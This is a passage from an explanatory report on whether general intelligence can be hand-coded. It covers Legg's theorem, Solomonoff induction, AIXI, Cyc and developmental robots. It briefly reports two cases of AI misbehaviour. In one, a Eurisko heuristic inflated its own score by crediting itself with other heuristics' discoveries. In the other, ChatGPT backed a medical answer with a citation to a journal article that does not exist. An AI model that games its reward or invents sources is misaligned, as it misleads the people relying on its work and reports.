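Legg does find a complexity threshold above which no one can prove that a predictor works. Suppose a short program searches through all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, and then prints that predictor. The program needs only some fixed code and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. If it found a proof, it would be a short description of a predictor that, by the theorem, has no short description, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of language and axioms, the threshold is around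 1,000 bits. Designers might still write a predictor above it, but they could never prove that it worked, so he expects the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

### Short definitions that nobody can run

Some universal methods have very short definitions. Ray Solomonoff published one in 1964, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program of length *L* gets a weight of 2^−*L*, so shorter programs count for more. The method discards programs that don't match the data and predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

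Suppose the data so far is 0101. In some language, a 5-bit program prints "01" forever, and an 8-bit program prints "0101" and then only 1s. If these were the only two programs, their weights would be 1/32 and 1/256, and the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 8/9. If a 0 then appeared, the second program would no longer fit the data.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the full method eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. It also handles data with random elements, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities behind it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, with a diagonal argument like Legg's, that no computable method can predict every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method can do so only because it isn't computable. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and there is no general way to tell them from programs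 that are just slow, so nobody can calculate the method's exact predictions.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time. For example, suppose it gives 80% of the weight to environments where the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing, and 20% to environments where the right button gives a reward of 10 and the left button gives nothing. If AIXI looks one step ahead, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 2 for the right, so it presses the right one. If it gets nothing, it rules out the second group of environments and presses the left button from then on.

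Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, although other agents can do better in some of them. Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's definition fits on one line. He argues that ideal rational behaviour has a simple description, though human intelligence may be messy.

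This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because a short definition isn't the same as a short program. For example, "the number of programs up to a million bits long that keep printing forever" is a short definition of a particular number, but nobody has a short program that finds it. Legg's proof also builds the contrary sequence by running the predictor. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, so its contrary sequence isn't computable, and the method isn't guaranteed to predict uncomputable sequences.

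Approximations don't solve the problem. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a version of AIXI that is as close to optimal as you like and can be approximated step by step by a program. The approximations eventually settle on the right answer, but you can't tell when they have. Sterkenburg likewise argues that using a computable rule for when to stop and answer gives you an ordinary computable predictor, which isn't universal. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, concludes that no computable approximation behaves like Solomonoff prediction in the long run.

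Approximations can still be useful. Hutter reports that one learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text is a limited approximation of the universal method, which might partly explain why the training works so well, though they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Sterkenburg thinks such comparisons explain very little, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation if you choose the programming language to suit it. Choosing the language builds in a prior, even in a method that sounds as if it assumes nothing. In the example above, a language in which the second program took only 2 bits would lower the probability of a 0 from 89% to 11%.

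### Does the world contain sequences like these?

Legg traces the need for complex predictors to sequences that take an extraordinary amount of computation to produce. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps for all large enough *n*. Given *n* bits of data, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps, keeps those whose output matches the data, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next bit. It needs no special number like *h*, and the same code works however complex the sequence is.

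This predictor has a contrary sequence too. But producing that sequence means running the predictor, which takes far more than 2^*n* steps for each bit, so the predictor doesn't have to learn it.

A physical process that produces data at a steady rate is probably well within Legg's limit, because the limit is already about 10^30 steps by the hundredth bit. This assumes that a program could simulate the process at all. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think that essentially any natural environment is computable, whereas Sterkenburg finds this hard to evaluate. If Rathmanner and Hutter are right, complexity alone doesn't stop a short program from learning to predict the world, given unlimited computation.

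But no real computer could run Legg's short predictor. With only 100 bits of data, it would have to try about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps in total. A practical predictor has to be much faster, and the diagonal argument then gives a sequence that could arise in practice. Each bit is the opposite of the predictor's output, so producing the sequence takes barely longer than running the predictor. An opponent with a copy of your program could use it to beat you at a guessing game every time, unless you chose at random. Weather isn't generated using the forecaster's program, so there is much less reason to expect it to contradict every forecast.

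Such sequences could still occur in real data, even though real data compresses well. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to put upper limits on the complexity of real datasets. If a model gives a probability of 99% to each of 1,000 correct labels, you can store the labels in about 15 bits plus the length of the model, instead of 1,000 bits. But 101010… compresses even better, and the predictor that follows the majority still gets every bit wrong. A learner's prior only has to suit the patterns the learner will meet, though, and that could take much less code than preparing for every possible pattern.

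For the same reason, Legg's theorem sets no minimum complexity for general intelligence as this report defines it. A generally intelligent system has to cope with many kinds of task, but it doesn't have to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity. People can't do that either. If a program could simulate someone's guesses, a slightly longer program could print a sequence in which that person would guess every term wrong.

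## What happened when researchers wrote common sense down by hand?

No theorem rules out a hand-written general intelligence, so researchers had to try writing one to find out whether people can. The longest attempt is Cyc, which the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote down common sense one statement at a time, in a form a computer could reason with, and expected Cyc to learn the rest from experience. In this section, "experience" mostly means reading what people have written and talking with them.

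### Why it looked possible

In 1958, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program called the Advice Taker. People would give it facts in logical notation, and it would deduce what followed. In his main example, someone is at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to be at the airport. Given rules about where people can walk and where they can drive, the program was meant to deduce that the person should walk to the car and then drive to the airport. People could improve the program by giving it more facts instead of rewriting it.

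In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave this approach a general justification, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent, including a person, must be such a system. If they were right, an ordinary computer could be generally intelligent with the right program. But the hypothesis leaves open where the symbols come from, so a system that learned all its rules would satisfy it as well as one whose rules people wrote.

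Expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a narrow field, seemed to support the idea. Dendral used chemists' rules to work out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure customers' orders, reportedly saved the company $40 million a year. But developers had to get the rules by questioning experts, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck described earlier, and the systems had no knowledge outside their specialties. Lenat often told of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots, according to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project published in April 2025.

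### AM and Eurisko run out of discoveries

Before Lenat began writing down common sense, he wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his 1976 doctoral thesis, a program meant to discover mathematical ideas for itself. According to Liu, Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly more general version might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each scored by how worthwhile it seemed, and always did the highest-scoring one. It reportedly rediscovered the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

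After a while, AM produced little of interest. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. By that estimate, AM's 250 heuristics would yield about 250 discoveries. AM couldn't invent heuristics, so it could make further progress only if Lenat added more.

Much of AM's success also came from the programming language Lisp. Mathematical functions are short in Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another meaningful function, whereas small changes to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown acknowledged this in 1984, after two critics argued that the published account of AM was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Lisp had given AM a prior that suited mathematics, which Lenat hadn't noticed when he wrote the program.

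Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also search for new heuristics, and he designed a language to make that search work better. One of its starting heuristics was that if a function is interesting, the inputs that give it extreme outputs may be interesting too. For example, if the function counts a number's divisors, this rule leads to primes, which have only two. Lenat also used Eurisko to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of *Traveller*, a game in which players build fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Most players built about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. A typical round destroyed 15 of its ships and 5 of the opponent's. At that rate, the opponent would have none left after four rounds, while Eurisko would still have 36.

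Eurisko won again in 1982 under different rules, but it had a lot of help from Lenat. He checked its results each morning, deleted bad heuristics and added others, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. One heuristic earned a very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Eurisko eventually stopped finding new heuristics, because the heuristics it used to search for them had limits of their own.

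Lenat concluded that people don't run out of ideas in this way because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge. A doctor, for instance, might think of treating an infection as surrounding an enemy. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that a lack of common sense was holding back almost every branch of AI, not just his own programs.

### How Cyc stores and uses a fact

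Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to a large Japanese AI programme. Lenat's team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but soon decided that Cyc needed the facts encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. An early test was to make Cyc understand "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." A reader has to know that people die only once, that Wellington must have been alive to feel sad, and that someone might mourn an old enemy.

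*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of common-sense knowledge. You have to be awake to eat, and you can't remember events that haven't happened yet. Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives two smaller lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't give two tables.

The team wrote these facts in a language called CycL, which puts a relation first and then the things it connects. With some punctuation left out, *(isa Socrates MaleHuman)* means that Socrates is a male human, and *(genls MaleHuman Human)* means that all male humans are human. Together they imply that Socrates is human. A simplified English version of the peanut butter example might need four statements:

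1. Peanut butter is a kind of substance.
2. Tables are a kind of discrete object.
3. If X belongs to a kind of substance, and Y is a piece of X, then Y belongs to the same kind.
4. If X belongs to a kind of discrete object, and someone cuts X in half, then neither half belongs to that kind.

If a user adds that Lump1 is peanut butter and that Half1 is a piece of Lump1, then asks whether Half1 is peanut butter, the inference engine can work backwards from the question. Statement 3 gives a "yes" if peanut butter is a kind of substance and Half1 is a piece of some peanut butter. Statement 1 meets the first condition and the user's two facts meet the second, so the answer is yes. Statement 3 doesn't apply to half a table, because no statement makes tables a substance, and statement 4 gives the answer no.

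General rules like these save a lot of writing. Someone who adds that honey is a kind of substance doesn't have to add anything about half a jar of honey. Cyc had one statement that any two professions are probably unrelated unless one is a type of the other, along with about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors". Lenat says that these replaced a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

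But the rules have exceptions. If you keep dividing peanut butter, you eventually get molecules that aren't peanut butter. Someone might also saw a long table into two usable short ones. Liu retells a case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

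Cyc therefore treats most statements as true by default. Given only that Pingu is a bird, it can infer that Pingu flies, but it withdraws that conclusion if someone adds that Pingu is a penguin. Lenat's team first gave each statement a numerical degree of certainty, such as 0.99982. They dropped this because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and builders of such systems tended to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc instead compares the arguments for and against a conclusion, sometimes using statements that one claim is less likely than another.

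Contexts deal with statements that are true only in some circumstances. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery or in total darkness. Each statement in Cyc belongs to one or more contexts with their own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people involved are healthy. One context might contain vampires and another might rule them out, without either making the other inconsistent. Before Cyc can use a statement from one context in another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share. Contexts also created more work for the people entering knowledge. By 2010, according to researchers whom Liu quotes, a trained specialist could easily take several minutes to choose the right context for a statement.

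### Why inference was slow

Lenat explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat* that formal logic lets a mechanical procedure reach the same conclusions a person would. But the procedure may take a very long time. If ten rules could apply at each step, a ten-step argument has ten billion possible chains, and Cyc had far more than ten rules to try.

A simpler language would make inference faster, but it would also leave out much of what people mean. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences look alike, but all Swedes have the same king, not the same mother. Logic can express the difference by stating either that one person is the king of every Swede, or that for each Swede some person is that Swede's mother. Cyc also had to handle beliefs about beliefs, such as what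 one government hopes another thinks.

Lenat chose an expressive language and gave up any guarantee that Cyc would find every valid conclusion. His team then wrote specialized inference programs for common types of problem. One might deal only with categories that can't overlap, so that Cyc could quickly rule out a mouse being a moose. The programs posted their results in a shared workspace. Liu reports that Cyc had 20 of these programs by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The most general one was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the team switched it off in 2010.

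When Cyc took too long to solve a problem, engineers often asked a human expert for a shortcut and added it to the system. They were therefore hard-coding many of Cyc's problem-solving methods as well as its facts.

### A million statements before learning could begin

In 1995, Lenat described Cyc as a way to make learning possible, not as a replacement for it. He argued that a machine needs common sense to understand language. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Lenat thought a few facts about police and demonstrators could determine who "they" are, but statistics about which words occur together could not.

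He made a similar argument about machine learning in general, writing that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows." A machine would need common sense in order to learn, but it would also have to acquire that common sense by learning. He proposed that people hard-code about a million statements by hand, so that Cyc could then read and learn the rest, with people writing less and less. Lenat admitted that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", but said they saw no alternative.

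Every learner needs a prior, but that prior could be a general preference for simple patterns rather than a million handwritten facts about everyday life.

The team's forecasts changed as the work went on:

| Year | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1985 | About 150 person-years of work to encode some 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 |
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years to complete Cyc |
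| 1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to start learning by reading |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within about ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007, and everything people collectively know by 2011 |

Lenat's team reached its target of a million handwritten statements in about 100 person-years, but Cyc didn't start learning by itself. Liu estimates that Cyc eventually contained about 30 million statements, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years to produce. That is twice the labour and 120 times the number of rules estimated in 1986, though that estimate was a minimum and many of Cyc's statements are simple facts rather than general rules. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the project, published few details, so Liu collected his figures from talks, articles and old web pages.

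If the bet had succeeded, each new statement should have become much cheaper to add as Cyc took over the work. By Liu's estimate, the cost fell from about $5 per statement between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. He suspects this was partly because later statements were specialized business rules that somebody had already written down, which are easier to encode than common sense. In 2023, after nearly four decades, people were still checking every general statement by hand before it went into Cyc.

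Cyc did have practical uses. From 2007, the Cleveland Clinic used it to search medical records for patients with particular heart conditions and operations. Lenat said that this required adding 120,000 statements, but that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If so, its general knowledge carried over to a new field, though people still had to prepare it for that field. Users also had to choose among possible interpretations of their questions, so Cyc relied on them for part of the language understanding that common sense was supposed to provide.

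### Why the bet didn't pay off

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of failure in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and he later applied his argument to Cyc. He thought everyday understanding consists mainly of skills, not beliefs. People learn how far apart to stand in a conversation, for example, and adjust the distance for a friend, a stranger or a noisy room, but few could write down a rule for it. If they did, they would need another rule to decide when it applied, and perhaps another for that one. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and purposes and are already involved in a situation, so some things stand out to them as relevant.

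Dreyfus would expect a mistake like the melted statue. But a fact may be missing only because nobody has written it down yet. Lenat's team wrote down a great many facts that people had never needed to put into words, and someone could always add a rule about statues. The regress shows that a list of rules will never cover every case, but people also misjudge unfamiliar situations, so complete coverage is too high a standard. It is harder to tell whether the number of missing rules becomes manageable, and Cyc's 30 million statements don't show that it does.

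Large language models are mixed evidence for Dreyfus's view. They learned a lot of common sense from text without having bodies, which counts against his emphasis on bodily involvement. But they store it as weights that nobody can read as a list of facts, which fits his claim that understanding doesn't have to consist of explicit beliefs.

Another explanation is that logic was the wrong way to represent knowledge. Stephen Wolfram argues this in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He developed Wolfram\|Alpha, which answers questions by computing. To predict how a machine would move, Cyc had to infer that pushing one part down would pull another up, whereas Wolfram\|Alpha could solve equations. Cyc might contain the statement that Mars is a planet, but Wolfram\|Alpha could calculate where Mars would be.

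However, Wolfram's system had the opposite weakness. If Mary had seven marbles and three fell down a drain, it couldn't work out how many were left, because it lacked the common-sense knowledge to turn the story into a subtraction. Wolfram hoped Cyc could do that part, but they never got to try it. His system is also largely handmade, so even if he is right about logic, his criticism supports a different kind of hard-coding from Cyc's, not necessarily learning.

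Translating ordinary English into logic was a bigger problem for Lenat's plan, because Cyc had to do this before it could learn by reading. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc's developers doing it, all simple sentences such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." In 2006, a system searched text for new facts and had Cyc check them. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. Liu suspects that much of what English sentences convey can't be expressed in logic. A less ambitious explanation is that it can, but nobody has found a reliable way to translate it.

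Cyc could also reach wrong conclusions even when each step of its inference was valid. It once generated a scenario in which terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, which is in a desert, with a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives. A person would dismiss this without working out which assumption was wrong. In anonymous accounts that Liu calls unverified, some former employees said that programmers often wrote special procedures to produce answers Cyc was supposed to derive from general principles. If this is true, Lenat may have learned little from successful demonstrations about whether his method worked.

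Outsiders couldn't easily check what Cyc could do. Wolfram says that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually said, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus." Cycorp released a small part of Cyc to the public in 2001 and a larger part for researchers, but later withdrew both. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's abilities. The limited testing may not have caused Cyc's problems, but it hid them, and it is now hard to tell how much the language, the inference engine and missing knowledge each contributed.

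Language models, developed outside the Cyc project, are the clearest evidence against Lenat's argument that language understanding and machine learning couldn't get far until someone had written down a large store of common sense. Developers trained the models without one, and they learned to handle many of the ambiguities he thought would stop them. Wolfram suggests that they picked up both logic and common sense from patterns in what people write, and that they could now generate many of the statements Cyc's staff typed in. Liu notes that by 2023 even Lenat and Marcus thought ChatGPT was often better than Cyc at understanding natural language.

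This doesn't prove that hard-coding common sense is impossible. Cyc was one project with one main designer, and by Liu's figures it cost about twice as much as training a single large language model. A better formal language or a larger team might have done more. But Lenat did the work by hand mainly because he believed learning couldn't begin without it, and that turned out to be wrong.

### Reasoning that people can audit

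Lenat and Marcus defend explicit knowledge on other grounds. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, beginning with explanation. If you keep asking such a system why it reached a conclusion, it should eventually get back to its basic assumptions and be able to give the source of each one. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which supported a medical answer with a convincing reference to a journal article that didn't exist, which a doctor discovered only by searching for it.

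According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a doctor looking for study participants could ask Cyc to find patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation. Cyc was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each patient it chose. A doctor who disagreed with a choice could then check whether the record was wrong, a rule was wrong, or the rule didn't apply.

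An audit can't show that the original statements are true. Cyc's reasoning about the melted statue would have been easy to follow, but it was wrong. But an engineer could find and correct the rule responsible, which is much harder to do with a fact stored across billions of weights. This advantage shrinks as arguments get longer, because a person has to read them, and one with hundreds of steps may be too long to check in practice.

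This defence is about trust, so it doesn't support the claim that people can write a program that is generally intelligent without learning, and Lenat and Marcus don't make that claim. They think a trustworthy general AI will need to combine language models with formal reasoning, for instance by using a language model to translate English into logic for a system like Cyc. Marcus helped Lenat finish the paper when Lenat knew he didn't have long to live. In his obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus calls the paper partly an appeal to reconcile the symbolic tradition with large language models. Developers have since built other systems that join neural networks to symbolic tools, and a later section covers them.

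Cycorp was still in business when Liu published his history in April 2025. It had been funded entirely by commercial work since 2016, and its known projects included IT support for a bank and predicting breakdowns at an oil company's pumping stations. Liu found that these projects used standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, much like products from Oracle or IBM, and he saw no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage. He wrote to Cycorp asking who ran it, how large Cyc had become and whether anyone had tested Cyc on public benchmarks, but got no reply.

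## What did machines built to develop like children learn?

While Lenat's team was typing facts into Cyc, other researchers tried Turing's plan of writing a small program and teaching it as one would teach a child. Their machines learned to predict the effects of their own movements, to reach for things and to match common words with pictures. None came close to what an ordinary two-year-old can do. In this section, "experience" means a machine's own interaction with a real or simulated world, except in the head-camera studies, where it means video from a camera worn by a child.

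### Turing's pleasure and pain machine

In a 1948 report, two years before he wrote about a child machine, Turing described trainable machines that he called unorganised machines. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, think he was probably the first person to consider building computers from simple, neuron-like units with largely random connections. In one design, a teacher could switch each connection on or off to turn a random network into a useful circuit. Turing claimed that a large enough network of this kind could do any job. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that the network as he defined it can't compute "one or the other, but not both", though a small change to the connections fixes this.

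Turing had no procedure for deciding which connections to switch off. He hoped to program a teaching method into a computer simulation, leave it running, and check its progress like an "inspector of schools". But hardly any electronic computers existed in 1948, so he worked on paper.

Another of his designs, the P-type, learned from reward and punishment. It has a table that gives an action for each of its states, plus an entry, 0 or 1, that determines the next state. At first, many entries are missing. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified example with five states:

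| State | Action | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Missing |
| 2 | B | 0, permanent |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative |
| 4 | A | Missing |
| 5 | B | 1, permanent |

An entry of 0 doubles the state's number to give the next state, and an entry of 1 doubles it and adds one. If the result is more than 5, the machine keeps subtracting 5 until it gets a number from 1 to 5. Starting in state 2, it does B and moves to state 4, where it does A. State 4 has no entry, so the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it in tentatively. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3, does B and returns to state 2.

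Suppose the trainer wants the machine to keep doing A. When it does B in state 3, the trainer gives it "pain", which erases every tentative entry. The next time it reaches state 4, it picks again. If it picks 1, it stays in state 4 and does A again. The trainer then gives it "pleasure", which makes all the tentative entries permanent.

The pain signal also erased the entry for state 3, whether or not that entry had contributed to the mistake. In a longer table, one signal might erase dozens of good choices along with a bad one. Turing did, however, train a P-type with an added memory until it could run any program, but only on paper.

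### A simulated infant on a grid

The psychologist Jean Piaget described how his three children came to understand objects and space in their first two years. Drescher (1980), in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I*, proposed using that account as the specification for a program. He thought earlier attempts to make programs learn from scratch had often relied on one or two simple tricks. He also wanted a way to tell whether a program was making progress, because real infants make such strange mistakes early on that a program imitating them perfectly might look like a failure.

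Drescher had built the program by the end of the decade, and he described it at length in *Made-Up Minds* (1991). In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993), Ramstad rewrote the program from the published description to find out whether the results depended on details that Drescher had left out.

The simulated infant has a body, one hand and a limited field of view in a world of seven by seven squares. It can take ten actions, such as moving the hand left, shifting its gaze or grasping. It receives about 140 on/off signals, such as "something is touching the left side of the hand" and "the hand is holding something". The program isn't told which signals go with which actions.

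It stores what it learns as schemas. Each one has a context, an action and a result, and predicts that taking the action in that context will produce the result. It starts with one empty schema for each action. With invented numbers, it might learn to grasp like this:

1. The hand ends up holding something after 5 of 100 grasps, and never after 900 other actions. Grasping rarely works, but nothing else works at all, so the program creates the schema "grasp → holding something".
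2. It then checks which signals were on before the successful grasps. Something was touching the left side of the hand before 6 of the 100 grasps, and 5 of those succeeded. None of the other 94 did. The program creates "touch on the left, grasp → holding something", which is right 83% of the time.
3. The one failure happened when the hand was touching the infant's own body, which it can't pick up. The body feels different from a toy, so the program can add a texture signal to the context and make the schema more reliable still.

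The first step matters because a program that looked only for reliable effects would have ignored grasping, which fails 95% of the time.

The program can also invent signals. One toy moves among four positions, so looking at any one of them reveals the toy only about a quarter of the time. But the toy stays put for about 200 steps on average, so if looking there worked a moment ago, it will probably work again. The program detects this pattern and creates a signal that means, in effect, "the toy is there". The signal stays on for a while even when the infant looks elsewhere. Piaget thought that very young infants lack the idea that objects persist, because they often lose interest in an object once it leaves their view. According to the publisher's description of Drescher's book, the program reproduced several early milestones in developing this idea.

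Ramstad ran his version 20 times. Every run learned that grasping closes the hand, and 18 learned that grasping works when something is touching the hand's left side. Nine learned that the hand should be open first. He estimated that a typical run also learned about 80% of the links between neighbouring hand positions and between neighbouring directions of gaze. His results matched Drescher's in 11 of the 12 categories he could test. But his program chose its actions at random and couldn't carry out plans, and his analysis left out the invented signals. He therefore confirmed that the method finds cause and effect, but not that it discovers persistent objects.

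Eighteen of his runs stopped early because they filled the space he allowed for schemas or for combinations of signals. None went beyond 10,000 steps, which would be less than three hours at one action per second. Drescher's original had also stopped when it ran out of memory, even though it used more than 4,000 processors.

A bigger computer would have let the program learn more about the grid, but there wasn't much more to learn. The program had little innate knowledge of its world, but Drescher had hard-coded its perception by dividing the world into meaningful signals, which made it easy to perceive. A real infant has to discover from light on its retina that hands exist.

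### Cog and robots that people raise

Builders of real robots had to deal with perception. The best-known attempt to build a childlike robot was Cog, a humanoid torso with 21 movable joints, cameras for eyes, and senses of hearing, touch and balance. Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT began the project in 1993 to explore theories of human intelligence, according to Adams, Breazeal and colleagues in *Humanoid Robots*. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) based it on development, social interaction, having a body, and combining many senses and skills. They wanted it to do many complex tasks, as a person can, instead of mastering one.

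The philosopher Daniel Dennett joined the team. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, he expected Cog's talents to include speaking and using its eyes to guide its hands.

In 1996 Matthew Marjanović, Brian Scassellati and Matthew Williamson described how the robot Cog learned to point. Cog looked at a target, moved its arm towards it, and then found its hand in the camera image. If the hand was too far to the left, for example, the program used the size of the gap to correct its map from eye positions to arm movements. Nobody had to label the right movement, because the robot could measure its error from the camera image.

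Other abilities relied more on the engineers, who built routines that let Cog follow a moving object, flick its eyes to a new one, and hold its gaze steady while its head turned. Cog never learned to talk or developed anything like the range of skills its designers had hoped for.

*Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) describes a developing machine as one with a body and a built-in developmental program, which controls how it develops mental abilities through its own real-time interactions with its surroundings. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer starts with a task, designs a way of representing it, and lets data adjust the details. The writer of a developmental program doesn't know what tasks the robot's future owners will teach it, so the program has to create its own representations, learn while it acts, and build complicated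 skills on simpler ones, as a child learns to hold a pen before learning to write.

Weng and colleagues argue that building a machine to develop like a child should be easier than programming each skill, because the principles of development are simpler than the world. The brightness of one point in a camera image depends on the lighting, the object's shape and surface, and the angle of view. A programmer who wants a robot to see has to account for all of these, whereas a developmental program only has to pick up the main statistical patterns in the images. Weng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which scientists connected young ferrets' optic nerves to the brain's hearing pathway. The ferrets' auditory cortex came to represent visual information, and the ferrets learned to use it for visual tasks. This suggests that one learning process can serve different senses, but it doesn't show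 what that process is, and even a simple one can be very hard to find.

Weng's robot, SAIL, had a "good" button and a "bad" button, much like Turing's pleasure and pain signals. After someone pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could find its way through similar corridors. After people showed it toys and guided its hand to them, it could recognize the toys and reach for them. In another paper, Weng's laboratory tested it on navigation, finding objects, directing its gaze, and the first steps of reaching, which infants learn early but which are hard for robots.

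These are modest skills, and they don't test the most ambitious part of the definition. The laboratory that wrote the program also chose the tasks, so it could have adjusted the program until it succeeded at them. A better test would be to give the robot to strangers and let them teach it whatever they liked.

### Curiosity as falling error

SAIL depended on a person to press its buttons. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner described a robot that could choose what to practise. In their Playground Experiment, they put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. Before each action, the robot predicted the resulting sensor readings. Its reward was learning progress, the fall in its prediction error over time.

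Suppose a robot can do four things, and tries each in blocks of 20. Its average errors, if it kept going for four blocks, might be:

| Activity | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Watching random flicker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biting a toy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Hitting a hanging toy | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

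The robot would look at the wall forever if it were rewarded for low error, and watch the flicker forever if it were rewarded for high error, or surprise. When the reward is learning progress, neither the wall nor the flicker earns anything, because the error never changes. After two blocks each of biting and hitting, biting has earned 0.20 and hitting 0.06, so the robot goes on biting. The next block of biting earns 0.12, but the one after that earns only 0.01, because there is little left to learn. The robot then switches to hitting, which now looks better.

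The robot had to compare its errors within one kind of activity. Otherwise it could move from the flicker to the wall and count the drop in error from 0.50 to zero as progress. Oudeyer and his colleagues' program therefore kept dividing the robot's experience into smaller groups of similar situations, each with its own predictor and record of errors. The robot also acted at random some of the time, because it couldn't discover progress in something it never tried.

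At first, the robot dog's behaviour had no clear pattern. It then went through periods of mostly looking around, biting or hitting, without much regard for what was in front of it. Later it began to bite the toy it could bite and hit the one it could hit. In a related experiment, it also came to direct sounds at a second robot that responded to them. The exact order varied between runs. Nobody had programmed a timetable, but simpler activities tended to come before more complicated ones.

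That is evidence that stages of development don't need a built-in schedule. But the designers had given the robot ready-made "bite" and "hit" actions and simple sensors to detect their results. The robot learned when to use those actions, not how to control its motors or recognize toys from raw images. It also had nothing left to do once it had mastered the activities on the mat.

Many robots designed to develop like children were meant partly as models of children. Oudeyer (2010) argues in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* that building robots can change how scientists think about behaviour in animals and people. A robot can do this without being very capable.

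### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

A more recent approach uses no robot and instead trains a neural network on what a real child saw and heard. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with transcribed speech covered about 1% of his waking life in that period.

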